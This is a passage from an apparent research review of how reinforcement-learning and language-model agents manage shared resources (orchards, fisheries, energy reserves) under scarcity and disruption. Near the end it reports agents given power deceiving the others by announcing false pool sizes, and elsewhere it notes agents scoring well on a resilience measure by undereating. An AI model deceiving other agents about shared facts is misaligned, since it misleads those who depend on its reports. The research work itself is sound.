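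Their work also gives some evidence of how trained agents react to scarcity. Selfish agents typically took the last apple in a patch, while those trained with shared rewards were more restrained. Switching from a restrained policy to a selfish one always increased the individual agent's reward, however many of the others showed restraint. Reward sharing changed what the agents did when a patch was nearly empty, but only by changing what they were trying to maximize.

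Willis and colleagues did not test whether a poorer orchard would require more sharing. They suggest greater scarcity as a subject for future work.

### Unfamiliar partners in the same orchard

Agents that preserve apples among themselves might fail to do so alongside others. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, designed the suite to test for this. Researchers can train their agents in a game for as long as they like, then freeze the policies and place the agents with bots they did not encounter in training. The trained agents are the majority in some tests and the minority in others. Other tests fill every place with copies of a single trained policy, to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

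The main score is the average reward of the trained agents, excluding the bots. Researchers rescale it so that a random agent scores 0 and an "exploiter" scores 1. The exploiter is trained directly in the test situation to maximize its own reward. In the open version of Commons Harvest, exploiters do poorly because they are too selfish to preserve the apples, so trained agents can score above 1.

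Agapiou and colleagues describe two tests for the open map. In each, five trained agents share the orchard with two bots that harvest unsustainably. The bots readily fire their beams in one test and never do in the other. The trained agents do best if they harvest sustainably and use their beams to keep the bots away from the patches.

Other maps make guarding easier. In one, a single agent can defend a room full of apples. In another, two agents have to defend a room together and trust each other to guard their doors and not overharvest. Taking turns in the rooms could produce as many apples with less inequality, but Agapiou and colleagues had never seen agents learn to do this on their own.

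In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) got much better results on the open map with a different training method. Roughly, the method makes an agent more likely to repeat actions that also benefit the others if its past interactions have gone well for it, and less likely if they have gone badly. Their best agent scored 1.63 on average across the two tests, compared with 0.94 for the best of the other methods. In recorded episodes with two exploiters, five copies of this agent kept more patches alive for longer than agents trained by standard methods did.

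The 1.63 is the result for the best of ten trained agents, following the rules of a Melting Pot contest, so a typical agent might do worse. A group can also earn more either by leaving apples to regrow or by driving off the bots, and the average reward does not show how much each contributed.

These tests change which other players the trained agents face, but not the map or the regrowth odds. Greedy bots can still make apples run low sooner than the trained agents are used to, which is a kind of unfamiliar scarcity. But the agents can see the bots and chase them away. An agent that copes by firing at intruders could not use that strategy in a drought, where the shortage comes from slower regrowth.

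### Richer and poorer orchards

In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) changed the number of apples between training and testing. Their game, HarvestPatch, has six agents and nearly the same rules as Commons Harvest, except that regrowth depends on the number of apples left in the whole patch. A program generated maps with one to 14 patches of varying size and density. The researchers trained agents on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 of these maps and tested them on 100 new ones.

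Agents trained on a single map performed quite differently on new maps. This gap shrank as the number of training maps grew, and it was close to zero at around 1,000. Training on many maps, some with many apples and some with few, evidently prepared agents for new maps of the same kind. However, the results are averaged over all 100 test maps, so they do not show whether agents were more careful where apples were scarce. The layout also varied with the number of apples, which makes the effect of scarcity even harder to isolate.

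The results were less encouraging when McKee and colleagues mixed agents with different training. An agent trained on one map earned its highest reward when its five partners had trained on 10,000 maps, while an agent trained on 10,000 maps earned its lowest when its partners had trained on only one. A plausible explanation is that broad training made agents more restrained and the others exploited this, but the researchers measured rewards in these groups, not how many apples each agent left behind.

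All of these experiments used the same regrowth odds in training and testing. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues' tests delete apples during play but don't change the odds either. To notice a change in the odds, an agent would have to remember how quickly apples used to grow back, or wait until the patches thinned out.

That delay could be harmful or harmless, depending on the agent's policy. In the five-place patch, halving all the regrowth odds halves the harvest, but the best number of apples to leave is still three. An agent that had learned to stop picking when three apples were left would harvest less without having to detect the change. An agent that had learned to pick at a steady pace, which was safe under the old odds, could strip the patch. The two agents might collect the same number of apples in training, but they would behave differently in a test with slower regrowth.

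## What happens when part of the resource suddenly disappears?

In the orchard experiments described so far, apples ran low during an episode only because players picked them. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues ran the first test in which apples vanished from Commons Harvest during play. They tested both trained agents and agents that used GPT-4.

### Nine ways to lose apples

The mildest schedule had one loss, at step 250. The second had losses at steps 50 and 250, and the harshest had losses at steps 50, 250 and 400. Combining these schedules with deletion probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 made nine scenarios. At 0.7, a tree with ten apples keeps about three. Three such losses with no regrowth in between would leave most trees with only the one apple that the program never deletes.

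That last apple keeps the tree alive, but the tree recovers slowly. Under the standard regrowth odds, a tree with room for five apples and only one left takes about 250 steps on average to grow a second, even if nobody touches it. A careful agent would therefore leave a thinned tree alone for a long time and pick elsewhere.

### How the resilience score works

The researchers devised a score for what they call cooperative resilience, because counting the apples eaten would not show how well a group coped. They define cooperative resilience as a group's ability to anticipate, prepare for, resist, recover from and transform in the face of events that threaten its joint welfare.

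The researchers first run the group without any disruption and plot a measure of its welfare over time as a reference curve. Then they run it with the disruption and plot the same measure. They do this for four measures: the apples still growing per agent, the trees still alive per agent, how evenly the agents have shared the harvest, and how hungry the group is. All four have to be expressed so that higher values are better.

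The disrupted curve is then split at its lowest point after the loss. The failure profile, F, covers the decline. It is the area under the disrupted curve from the loss to the low point, divided by the area under the reference curve over the same steps. The recovery profile, G, is the same ratio from the low point to the end of the period. If the loss comes at time t, the decline lasts a steps and the recovery period lasts b steps, the score for that measure is

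J = (t + F·a + G·b) / (t + a + b).

Suppose an orchard normally holds 60 apples throughout a 100-step run. A loss occurs at step 40, and the count reaches its lowest point at step 60. The orchard averages 30 apples during the decline and 45 afterward, so F is 30/60, or 0.5, and G is 45/60, or 0.75. The score is (40 + 10 + 30)/100, or 0.80.

The score depends partly on when the loss happens, because the 40 steps before it count as perfect. If the loss had come at step 10, with the same decline and recovery over the next 60 steps, the score would have been 0.71. A group that lost every apple at step 40 and never got one back would still score 0.40.

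When there are several losses, the researchers combine the scores in a way that favors improvement. For two losses with scores J₁ and J₂, the combined score is

[(J₁ + J₂)/2] × (1 + J₂ − J₁).

A group that scores 0.6 after the first loss and 0.8 after the second gets a combined score of 0.84, higher than either. With the scores reversed, it gets 0.56. The formula is meant to reward groups that learn from a bad experience, but as a side effect, lowering a first score that is above 0.5 raises the combined score. For example, a group that scores 0.8 both times gets 0.80, less than the group that scored only 0.6 after the first loss.

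The last step is to take the harmonic mean of the four measures, which is four divided by the sum of their reciprocals. This gives more weight to low values than an ordinary average does, so a group can't fully make up for going hungry by keeping its trees alive. If apples, trees and equality each score 0.8 but hunger scores 0.4, the harmonic mean is 0.64, compared with an ordinary average of 0.70.

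### High scores without restraint

The reference curve shows what a group normally does, which may not be sensible. Suppose one group normally keeps 60 apples growing and averages 45 while recovering from a loss. Another normally lets its orchard dwindle to 10 apples and averages 9 after the same loss. The careful group's recovery profile is 0.75 (45/60), and the careless group's is 0.9 (9/10).

In *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent AI*, Keren, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2021) base their measure of resilience on the fraction of its original reward that a group keeps when its environment changes. They point out that this measure has a similar problem, because a group whose agents repeatedly do nothing may rate as highly resilient. They suggest reading the measure alongside the reward the group earns, or comparing it with a baseline.

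Even with a good reference curve, a high score shows only that welfare held up. Apples may survive because agents chose to leave them, were slow to find them, or kept knocking one another out of the way. The last could have happened in these tests, since the beam moved any agent it hit to a place far from the apples. Perolat and colleagues' orchard had already recovered in much the same way, through conflict. To tell whether agents showed restraint, an observer would need to know what they did when they stood next to a nearly bare tree and could have picked from it.

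### Deleted apples and greedy visitors

Both kinds of agent generally scored lower as the losses became larger or more frequent. The GPT-4 agents' scores fell more steeply, and the trained agents generally did better. The GPT-4 agents picked apples quickly, and after the losses all their trees eventually disappeared. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues attribute the gap to the trained agents' practice and to the GPT-4 agents not fully understanding how picking affected later growth.

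Scores did not always fall with more losses or a higher deletion probability. At a deletion probability of 0.3, the trained agents scored higher with three losses than with two. With two losses, they scored higher at a probability of 0.5 than at 0.3. The researchers suggest that the first result reflects the reward for improving between losses, and see it as a sign that the score captures adaptation.

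The trained agents may not have adapted. They used simple feedforward networks, which have no built-in memory of earlier steps. If the networks stayed fixed during the tests, as is usual, the agents couldn't have learned anything from the first loss that would help with the second. The formula can still produce a higher score, for instance if the first loss happened to hit the orchard at a worse moment. The published curves average only five episodes, so small differences between neighboring scenarios could also be due to chance.

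In the separate tests with two overharvesting bots, the result was reversed, and the GPT-4 agents scored higher for all three lengths of stay. The bots joined the GPT-4 groups in round 10 and stayed for 5, 10 or 15 rounds. They joined the other groups at step 100 and stayed for 25, 50 or 75 steps. Longer stays lowered the scores of both kinds of group.

The researchers compared how fast the apple count fell before and after the bots left. In the trained groups, the rate stayed the same, which they read as a sign that the agents kept harvesting as before. In the GPT-4 groups, the rate changed and the count moved back towards its normal course. They infer that the GPT-4 agents may have adjusted their strategy in response to the bots.

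That is plausible, because the GPT-4 agents had a written memory and a module for reflecting on past events, so they could in principle remember the intruders and plan around them. But the slope of the apple count is weak evidence for it, because the count should fall more slowly once two heavy harvesters leave, even if the other agents don't change their behavior. The two published examples also come from visits of different lengths, the longest for the trained agents and the middle length for GPT-4. Records of what each agent picked before, during and after the visit would be much better evidence.

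Timing also differed between the two kinds of group, since in a GPT-4 round each agent in turn could carry out a whole plan. The researchers matched step 250 with round 25, which suggests about ten steps to a round, but they matched 25 steps of bot activity with five rounds. The bots in the GPT-4 groups moved only half the time, which would bring the number of bot moves back to about 25. Still, a GPT-4 agent could take several apples from a thin tree before anyone else could react, which the trained agents couldn't do because they all moved at once.

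Each group was also scored against its own reference curve, so the GPT-4 agents' higher scores after the bots' visit mean that they stayed closer to their own usual results, which may have been worse than the trained agents' usual results.

### People and GPT-4 in the same orchard

The next study, *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, addressed this problem by giving all groups a common reference. It compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents, each with and without communication. The orchard had six trees and room for 64 apples. All groups faced the same nine conditions, which combined one, two or three losses with three deletion probabilities. This time, a bot that harvested unsustainably was present throughout every episode.

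People controlled their characters by keyboard and, like the artificial agents, saw only the area around them. The researchers told them to collect as many apples as possible and explained how the apples regrew. In the communication condition, people could send ten-second voice messages, and GPT-4 agents could send texts of up to 50 words.

Both populations played the scenarios from mildest to harshest. After each one, the GPT-4 agents answered 20 questions about what had happened and stored the lessons for the next. Both populations could therefore learn as they played, so their experience increased along with the severity of the losses. A group whose score held steady in the later scenarios might have been able to cope with harsh losses from the start, or it might have improved with practice.

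To build the common reference, the researchers averaged five undisturbed episodes for each of the four conditions, took the median of each average over time, then took the median of those four numbers. This makes the groups comparable, but it mixes a group's ordinary harvesting habits with its response to the losses, so the groups' scores could differ even if the deletions affected them equally. Suppose the common reference is 30 apples. People who normally keep 40 apples growing and drop to 32 would score above 1, although they lost a fifth of their stock. GPT-4 agents that normally keep 20 and drop to 18 would score 0.6, although they lost only a tenth.

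People scored higher than GPT-4 agents across the scenarios, even when the agents could communicate, and people's scores stayed fairly steady as the losses grew. Communication helped people only a little. Without communication, the GPT-4 agents' scores fell sharply as the losses became more severe. Agents that could communicate scored higher at every level of loss and did well in several intermediate scenarios, but they still did badly when losses were both frequent and large.

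People also left more apples and trees than the GPT-4 agents did, and the agents left more of both when they could communicate. However, people and GPT-4 agents seem to have collected apples at similar rates, judging by the time between one apple and the next. The researchers suggest that people avoided taking the last apples on a tree, while GPT-4 agents tended to take them.

This explanation fits the regrowth rule, under which two groups that harvest at the same rate can get very different results depending on which apples they take. But the researchers inferred it from averages and did not count how often each kind of player passed up a last apple. The GPT-4 agents may also have had fewer full trees to choose from after their early picking.

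Communication seems to have helped mainly by spreading information. Most messages from both people and GPT-4 agents reported what the sender could see. People asked more questions, while GPT-4 agents more often described their own plans. Both groups rarely proposed a joint strategy or tried to reach an agreement, so the GPT-4 agents' improvement probably did not depend on formal deals about how much to pick. Equality was slightly lower with communication, which the researchers attribute to players keeping the bot away from the apples.

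The researchers think other language-model agents with planning, reflection and memory may share these weaknesses. But they tested only GPT-4, which was released in 2023, so the comparison is a poor guide to how current models would do.

A later test with only people ran for 1,000 steps, four times as long as before, and apples regrew more slowly. The researchers left out GPT-4 agents because those agents had already emptied the orchard before step 250 in the shorter test.

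People coped well. With communication, all nine scores were above 0.79. Without it, scores were also high, except for one clear drop when three losses occurred at the lowest deletion probability. Scores rose again in harsher scenarios, which the researchers interpret as a sign that people adapted over time.

Apples in the orchard fell to roughly a quarter of capacity and trees to about 60%, or around 16 apples on three or four trees. The permanent bot may have destroyed some of the missing trees, and the players may have protected the rest both by holding back themselves and by keeping the bot away. Regrowth was slower from the start of each episode, so the test does not show whether people would notice growth slowing down.

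### Training agents with a learned reward

If agents trained only to collect apples tend to pick trees bare, a different reward might teach them not to. In *Learning Reward Functions for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) tried to derive such a reward from the resilience score. They began with two agents that could see the whole map, an eight-by-eight grid with one tree of 16 apples.

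First, they recorded 500 runs in which the agents moved at random. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, with a deletion of apples at step 500. They gave every run a resilience score and ranked the runs. They then searched for a reward function that would give higher-ranked runs a larger total reward. In one version, if run i ranks above run j and their total rewards are Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the method tries to minimize

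max(0, δ − (Rᵢ − Rⱼ)),

where δ is a required margin. The penalty is zero once the better run's reward exceeds the other's by at least δ, and it grows as the gap shrinks or reverses.

The researchers tried 27 set-ups. Some used only the learned reward, and others added a reward for each apple an agent ate. Several produced high resilience scores by making agents so cautious that they ate little. The researchers could not detect this underuse from the score alone, so they also looked for high rewards, few last apples eaten and consistent results. They chose a version that combined both rewards and used hand-picked features of the orchard.

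The main test consisted of 500 episodes of up to 5,000 steps, with three disruptions. Some apples disappeared at step 1,250, regrowth slowed temporarily from step 2,500, and one agent moved at random from step 3,750 to 3,900. Agents with the combined reward ate the last apple in only 13.2% of episodes. They also ate more apples and kept the orchard going longer than agents trained by standard methods.

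Their resilience scores were significantly higher than those of agents trained by a standard method to collect apples for themselves, but not significantly different from those of agents trained with QMIX, which trains agents jointly to raise the group's total reward. The QMIX agents ate fewer apples and their episodes ended sooner, so similar scores again went with quite different harvests.

The temporary slowdown is a rare case in which the odds of regrowth change during play. But the published results cover whole episodes with all three disruptions, so they do not show whether agents picked less while regrowth was slow or had enough apples in reserve to get through it.

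The agents may also have succeeded by keeping apart. With the combined reward, one agent roamed widely while the other stayed near the right-hand edge. When the agents were rewarded only for apples, they crowded into the same corner and competed for the same fruit. The designers had built in some of the separation by hand-picking features that encouraged agents to keep apart and stay near plentiful apples. Less competition could save the last apple even if neither agent had learned to recognize a tree that was running out.

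Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues then repeated the procedure with four agents and three trees on a larger map, where regrowth could bring the total back to only 16 apples. They ran 50 episodes of up to 2,000 steps, with one deletion at step 300.

| Training | Average resilience score | Average apples eaten | Average episode length | Episodes in which agents ate the last apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
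| Learned reward plus apples | 0.889 | 22.9 | 1,923 steps | 6 of 50 |
| Apples only | 0.814 | 16.7 | 1,450 steps | 25 of 50 |
| None (random moves) | 0.274 | 14.5 | 760 steps | 50 of 50 |

The combined reward led to significantly longer episodes and more apples eaten than the reward for apples alone. Resilience scores did not differ significantly between the two groups, and they varied widely within each group. Agents rewarded only for apples had an average resilience score above 0.8, even though they ate the last apple in half their episodes.

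## Can groups of language models keep an unchanging fishery or pasture going?

Many groups of language-model agents empty their lake even when nothing has disturbed it, so if a group empties its lake after disease kills some of the fish, the disease may not be the cause. Most of the evidence on undisturbed resources comes from GovSim and its variants. Newer models have done better, but the results also depend on whether the agents can talk, how their instructions are worded and who else is in the group.

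### Fish, grass and clean water

In GovSim, five agents share a resource for up to twelve months. The resource doubles after each harvest, up to a limit of 100 units. Piatti and colleagues wrote three scenarios around this rule. The first is a fishery. In the second, the agents are shepherds who decide how many sheep to put on 100 hectares of grass, and each sheep eats one hectare a month. In the third, they own factories beside a river, and each pallet of widgets they make pollutes 1% of the water. The unpolluted water doubles each month, as the fish and grass do.

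The models did better with fish than in the other two scenarios. The arithmetic is identical in all three, so a group that fully understood it should do equally well in each. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the fishery involves only one quantity, while the other scenarios involve two, such as sheep and grass.

### The results in 2024

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models in groups of five agents, with every agent in a group running on the same model. Each model played each of three scenarios five times, for 15 runs per model. GPT-4o did best, lasting the full twelve months in eight runs (53.3%). Claude 3 Opus did so in seven runs, GPT-4-turbo in six, Qwen-110B in three and GPT-4 in one.

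Most of the other models failed almost immediately. Groups running on Llama-3-70B, for example, lasted one month, with the five agents taking an average of 20 units each, the entire stock. In the first month, agents have to harvest before they can talk to each other. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the main reason for such early collapses.

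Discussion clearly helped the groups that got past the first month. When Piatti and colleagues removed it for the four models with survival rates above 10%, the agents overused the resource by about 22% more. Agents that could talk usually agreed on limits at or below the sustainable harvest.

The researchers also tried a hint based on universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way. They added a sentence to each agent's memory stating how much everyone could take without shrinking the resource the next month. With this hint, groups survived about four months longer on average.

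However, the hint contains the answer as well as the moral idea. Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, compared versions of such prompts and found that most of the improvement came from the explicit number. Prompts with explicit figures consistently worked better than abstract ethical ones.

The numerical hint can also correct excessive caution. In Curvo and colleagues' fishery, GPT-4o groups survived all twelve months without the hint, but each agent caught only about 71 of a possible 120 tons. With the hint, each caught 116 tons.

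This makes the hint unsuitable for testing whether agents can adapt to a changing resource. The simulation calculates the number from the current stock and growth rate, so after a loss of fish it would give the agents the new limit, and they could respond perfectly without noticing the loss.

### Could the agents work out a safe harvest?

To find out why so many groups failed, Piatti and colleagues gave each model four sets of 150 short problems outside the game. They then compared each model's scores with how long its groups had survived.

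| Task | Share of the differences in survival time that the scores account for |
|---|---|
| Answer basic questions about how the simulation works | 69% |
| Choose a sustainable harvest without talking to anyone | 92% |
| Calculate the sustainable limit, assuming that everyone harvests equally | 76% |
| Calculate the limit after forming a belief about what the others will do | 82% |

No model chose a sustainable harvest more than 30% of the time when it had to decide alone. Piatti and colleagues conclude that most groups failed because the models could not think through the long-term effects of their harvests on the group.

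The scores fit this diagnosis but don't establish it, because a more capable model is likely to do better both on the problems and in the game, whichever skill matters most. The best groups also survived much more often than expected from the 30% figure, probably because one agent with a sensible limit could persuade the rest during the discussion.

Later results suggest that a model can solve problems about sustainable harvesting and still overharvest in a simulation. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave six models similar problems for a different shared-resource game, and GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount every time. In Curvo and colleagues' fishery, groups running on the same model emptied the lake in the first month in all three runs. The prompts and rules differed, so the comparison is not strict, but arithmetic errors alone are unlikely to explain why the groups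 emptied the lake.

Those GPT-4o-mini agents took exactly 20 tons each, dividing the whole stock equally instead of just the half they could safely take. *Theory of Scene* describes the same mistake in a 2026 model. When the researchers removed part of the reasoning instructions, the agents split the pool's full capacity among themselves. Agents can therefore divide a resource fairly and still fail to preserve it.

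How the scenario is described also affects the outcome. Curvo and colleagues rewrote the fishery as a shared house where the occupants have to clear away trash, but kept the same mathematical structure. Eight models that had failed in the fishery were also tested on this version, and five of them lasted twelve months in every run.

### Greedy newcomers and weaker partners

A group that can manage a lake may fail when a less careful member joins. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three months, then added a fifth. The newcomer had not seen the earlier months and was told to maximize its own profit without regard for the others.

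With a newcomer in the group, the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average catch per agent fell from 66 units to 35. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a large harvest in its first month and cut back after the others talked to it. The drop in survival is only three runs out of 15, which could be chance, but shorter survival times and greater inequality also suggest that the newcomer did harm.

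Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, found a much stronger effect without instructing any agent to be greedy. They trained one copy of the model Qwen3-32B on invented documents in which most AI users want to exploit others, and another copy on documents in which most want to help. When one agent of the first kind was placed among four ordinary ones, none of the 15 groups reached month twelve. With an agent of the second kind, 14 of 15 groups did.

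Curvo and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models. Groups of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent survived in every run. With three DeepSeek-V3 and two GPT-4o-mini agents, one run in three lasted the full year, and groups with a GPT-4o-mini majority never did. The weaker agents usually cut their catch after the others talked to them, but they had already taken too much in the first month.

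These groups faced something close to a sudden loss of stock. Suppose four agents take ten tons each in the first month and the fifth takes 20. The lake then starts the second month with 80 tons, and the safe catch is eight tons each. If the agents agree on ten each, the safe catch for a full lake, they leave 30 tons, which grow to 60. After another month at ten tons each, only ten tons remain. These grow to 20, and the agents take them all in the fourth month.

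Groups of only GPT-4-turbo agents managed the lake perfectly, but groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted 3.7 months on average. That is close to what this mistake would produce, although other kinds of overfishing could cause a collapse as quickly. The DeepSeek-V3 agents, by contrast, temporarily took less than usual when the stock was low. Two models that look almost identical in an undisturbed lake can therefore respond very differently when the stock is lower than expected.

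### Newer models

The original results are now mainly of historical interest. In Curvo and colleagues' fishery, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 reached month twelve in all three runs when the agents could communicate and were not given the hint. The small models in the same study still failed within about two months.

Small models have since partly caught up. Silverio et al. found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small model trained to imitate a larger one's reasoning, could sustain the resource. In *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025), models trained for reasoning did better than general-purpose models of similar size. Newer models also depended less on prompts that spelled out the limits.

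Groups of models still sometimes fail to sustain an unchanging resource. Rehm tested eight models from four companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a fishery with a constant capacity of 100 units. The five agents could talk to each other and together needed 35 units each round, well below the sustainable harvest of 50. Even so, only 72.5% of the 40 runs reached round twelve, and 52.5% did so without any agent running out of food.

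When Rehm let the agents write and vote on binding laws, these figures rose to 85% and 75%. The second increase is no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons in the study, so the benefit of the laws is uncertain. Either way, if a quarter or more of the groups get into trouble while the lake is stable, a similar failure rate in a shrinking lake would be weak evidence that the shrinkage caused the failures.

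Removing communication makes the baseline much worse. *Theory of Scene* ran GovSim without discussion or the hint, using the 2026 model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 50 games per scenario. It measured survival as the average share of the twelve rounds that a group lasted, so its percentages are not comparable with the survival rates above. Agents with ordinary reasoning instructions lasted 46.5% of the rounds in the fishery, 21.3% in the pasture and 11.7% in the pollution scenario, an average of 26.5%.

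Asking the agents to predict one another raised the average only to 32.2% of the rounds, because agents that expected the others to harvest heavily tried to harvest first. The researchers' own method told each agent to decide whether the resource had to be divided and, if so, to take the share that went with its label, A0 to A4. Groups using this method lasted 85.2% of the rounds, so a good part of the ordinary agents' failure came from poor coordination.

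Small changes in wording can also change the baseline results. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told agents in their prompts whether they liked, trusted or listened to one another. Groups generally did better when all these relations were positive than when all were negative. Compared with saying nothing about relations, positive statements made little difference to GPT-4.1 in groups of five, often helped Llama-3.3-70B and sometimes harmed GPT-4.1-mini. Even describing every relation as neutral changed the results. To measure the effect of a resource shift, researchers therefore need to keep the rest of the prompt exactly the same.

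None of these studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026, which may well do better. But even a perfect survival rate would not show that a group could adapt. In Curvo and colleagues' fishery, the GPT-4o groups that caught too little each took about 30 tons a month. They would survive a fall in capacity from 100 tons to 65, or a fall in the growth factor from 2 to 1.5, without changing their catch. The GPT-4-turbo groups each took the full sustainable catch of 50 tons a month, and would ruin the lake in either case unless they cut back.

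### Equal and unequal power

Borah's game, SovSim, adapts an experiment with human groups in which some members have more power than others. Four agents share a pool of $120 for twelve rounds. After each harvest, the remaining money doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. Agents see the size of the pool and a summary of earlier rounds, but they cannot talk to each other.

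In the equal-power version, each agent can take up to $30 a round. Five of the six models in the main comparison kept the pool going in every run and generally held it near capacity. The sixth, o4-mini, kept the pool going in two of five runs.

SovSim gives agents much less reason to overharvest than GovSim does, which may explain why this result differs from the poor results without communication in *Theory of Scene*. In SovSim, each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves in the pool. An agent that takes an extra $3 therefore earns $1 and loses 75 cents, a net gain of only 25 cents that round. The other agents lose 75 cents each, so the group would earn most by never taking anything. In GovSim, an agent keeps the full value of every ton it catches and earns nothing from the fish left in the lake until someone catches them.

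Some of the restraint also seems to have depended on there being later rounds. Llama-3.3-70B groups earned $920 in every run, exactly what they would earn by taking the sustainable $60 in each of the first eleven rounds and emptying the pool in the twelfth. Their agents took more than an equal share of the sustainable harvest in 8.3% of their decisions, or one round in twelve, which fits this pattern.

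Borah then gave one agent more power. A "boss" has the same $30 limit as the others but chooses after seeing what they took. A "king" also chooses last and can take everything that remains. In the final version, the king alone sees the true size of the pool and gives the others a figure that may be false.

| Model | Survival rate with equal power | With a boss | With a king | With a king who announces the pool's size |
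|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from only five runs, but several of the drops are too large to dismiss. The words "king" and "peasant" do not seem to explain the drops, since GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini behaved almost the same when Borah replaced the titles with neutral labels. Across all eleven models in the full study, pools ran out sooner when the powerful agent took a larger share of what the others had left.

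Kings announced a false stock figure in 108 of 115 rounds, and for five of the six models the figure was usually too low. Agents that cut their harvest after hearing a figure that was too low would be reacting sensibly to what they had been told, but an observer who knew the true stock might think them needlessly cautious.

### The test that GovSim left for later

Piatti and colleagues kept the resource's growth rule and capacity the same in all their experiments. They listed "coordinated adaptation" among the subjects for future work, such as adapting to a sudden shrinkage of the resource or a change in its reproduction rate. They noted that people can adjust their shared rules quickly in such cases, and that GovSim's modular design would let researchers test whether language-model agents can too.

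The agents have to coordinate the adjustment because it may not be enough for only some of them to cut back. If a lake's stock falls from 100 tons of fish to 60, for example, the safe catch falls from ten tons per agent to six. If three of the five agents cut back to six tons and the other two keep taking ten, the lake starts the next month with 44 tons.

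## Do language-model agents take less where the resource regrows more slowly?

In the most direct test so far, agents did not cut their use enough when the resource regrew more slowly. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave groups of four agents a shared energy reserve and varied its refill rate between sets of runs. The groups kept the reserve in good condition as long as it could replace what they needed. When their needs exceeded its fastest regrowth by just 10%, groups on all three models overdrew it.

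### The energy reserve

Each agent manages electricity for one user, who has a surplus of 7.25 kWh by day and a demand of 10 kWh at night. The agent divides the surplus between a private battery and the shared reserve. At night, it can switch off up to 3 kWh of demand, then uses its battery and requests the rest from the reserve. If the reserve can't meet all the requests, every agent gets the same fraction of its request, and the utility grid supplies the remainder at a high price.

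An agent that stores its entire surplus is still 2.75 kWh short each night, which makes 11 kWh for the group. The reserve holds up to 60 kWh, starts at 30, and follows the logistic rule, so its regrowth peaks at rK/4 a round when it is half full. The demand-to-yield ratio, ρ, divides the group's shortfall by this peak:

ρ = 11 / (rK/4).

At a ratio of 0.8, the reserve can regrow by up to 13.75 kWh a round, more than the 11 kWh the group needs. At 1.2, it can regrow by at most 9.17 kWh, so a group that takes the full 11 kWh every night will eventually run it down.

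To measure overuse, the researchers compared the reserve at the end of each night with the half-full level at which it refills fastest. If that level is M and the reserve ends the night at S, then

reserve gap = the average over all rounds of max(0, M − S)/M.

A reserve that stayed at 15 kWh when M was 30 would have a gap of 0.5, and one that was always empty would have a gap of 1. Rounds that end above M count as zero. Heavy use wears down the reserve's capacity, which lowers M and makes the gap look smaller, so the researchers reported lost capacity separately.

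### Results at four growth rates

Every group had four copies of the same model, which was GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3. Each model played ten runs of 24 rounds at each ratio, and the agents did not know when a run would end. Their needs, instructions and starting reserve were the same throughout.

| Demand-to-yield ratio | Regrowth rate | Peak regrowth per round | Gap, GPT-5.4-mini | Gap, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Gap, Grok-4.3 |
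|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.917 | 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.733 | 11.00 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.667 | 10.00 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 1.2 | 0.611 | 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

For each model, every run at a ratio of 1.1 had a larger gap than every run at 1.0, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. At 1.1, the average reserve fell below its most productive level between rounds 8 and 12, depending on the model. At 1.2, this happened between rounds 5 and 7, and the reserve was practically empty at some point in 29 of the 30 runs.

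A small cut in each agent's electricity use would have prevented this. At a ratio of 1.2, the group's shortfall exceeded peak regrowth by 1.83 kWh a round. Each agent could have covered its share by switching off about 0.5 kWh of the 3 kWh it was able to switch off, or slightly more as the capacity wore down. Instead, the groups bought energy from the grid, at least 93% of it in the second half of the run.

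The agents failed because the group's needs exceeded what the reserve could replace, not simply because the reserve recovered slowly. In an extra set of runs, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues raised the regrowth rate to 0.90, nearly the rate in the abundant condition, but also raised the group's shortfall to 16.2 kWh, which kept the ratio at 1.2. All three models drained the reserve even further, with gaps between 0.63 and 0.72.

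### What the agents requested

At a ratio of 1.2, the groups' requests over the first twelve rounds averaged 1.21 times peak regrowth. The average was 1.04 for GPT-5.4-mini, 1.11 for Grok-4.3 and 1.48 for Gemini-3.1-flash-lite.

The Grok groups requested as much on average as a group that made no attempt to save would. In such a group, every agent would store its whole surplus, switch nothing off and request whatever it still lacked. The batteries start with some charge, so the group would request only 1 kWh on the first night, then 11 kWh every night after that. Over twelve rounds, this averages 10.2 kWh, or 1.11 times peak regrowth. Under the published rules, the group's reserve gaps would be about 0.36 at a ratio of 1.1 and 0.58 at 1.2, which also match Grok's almost exactly.

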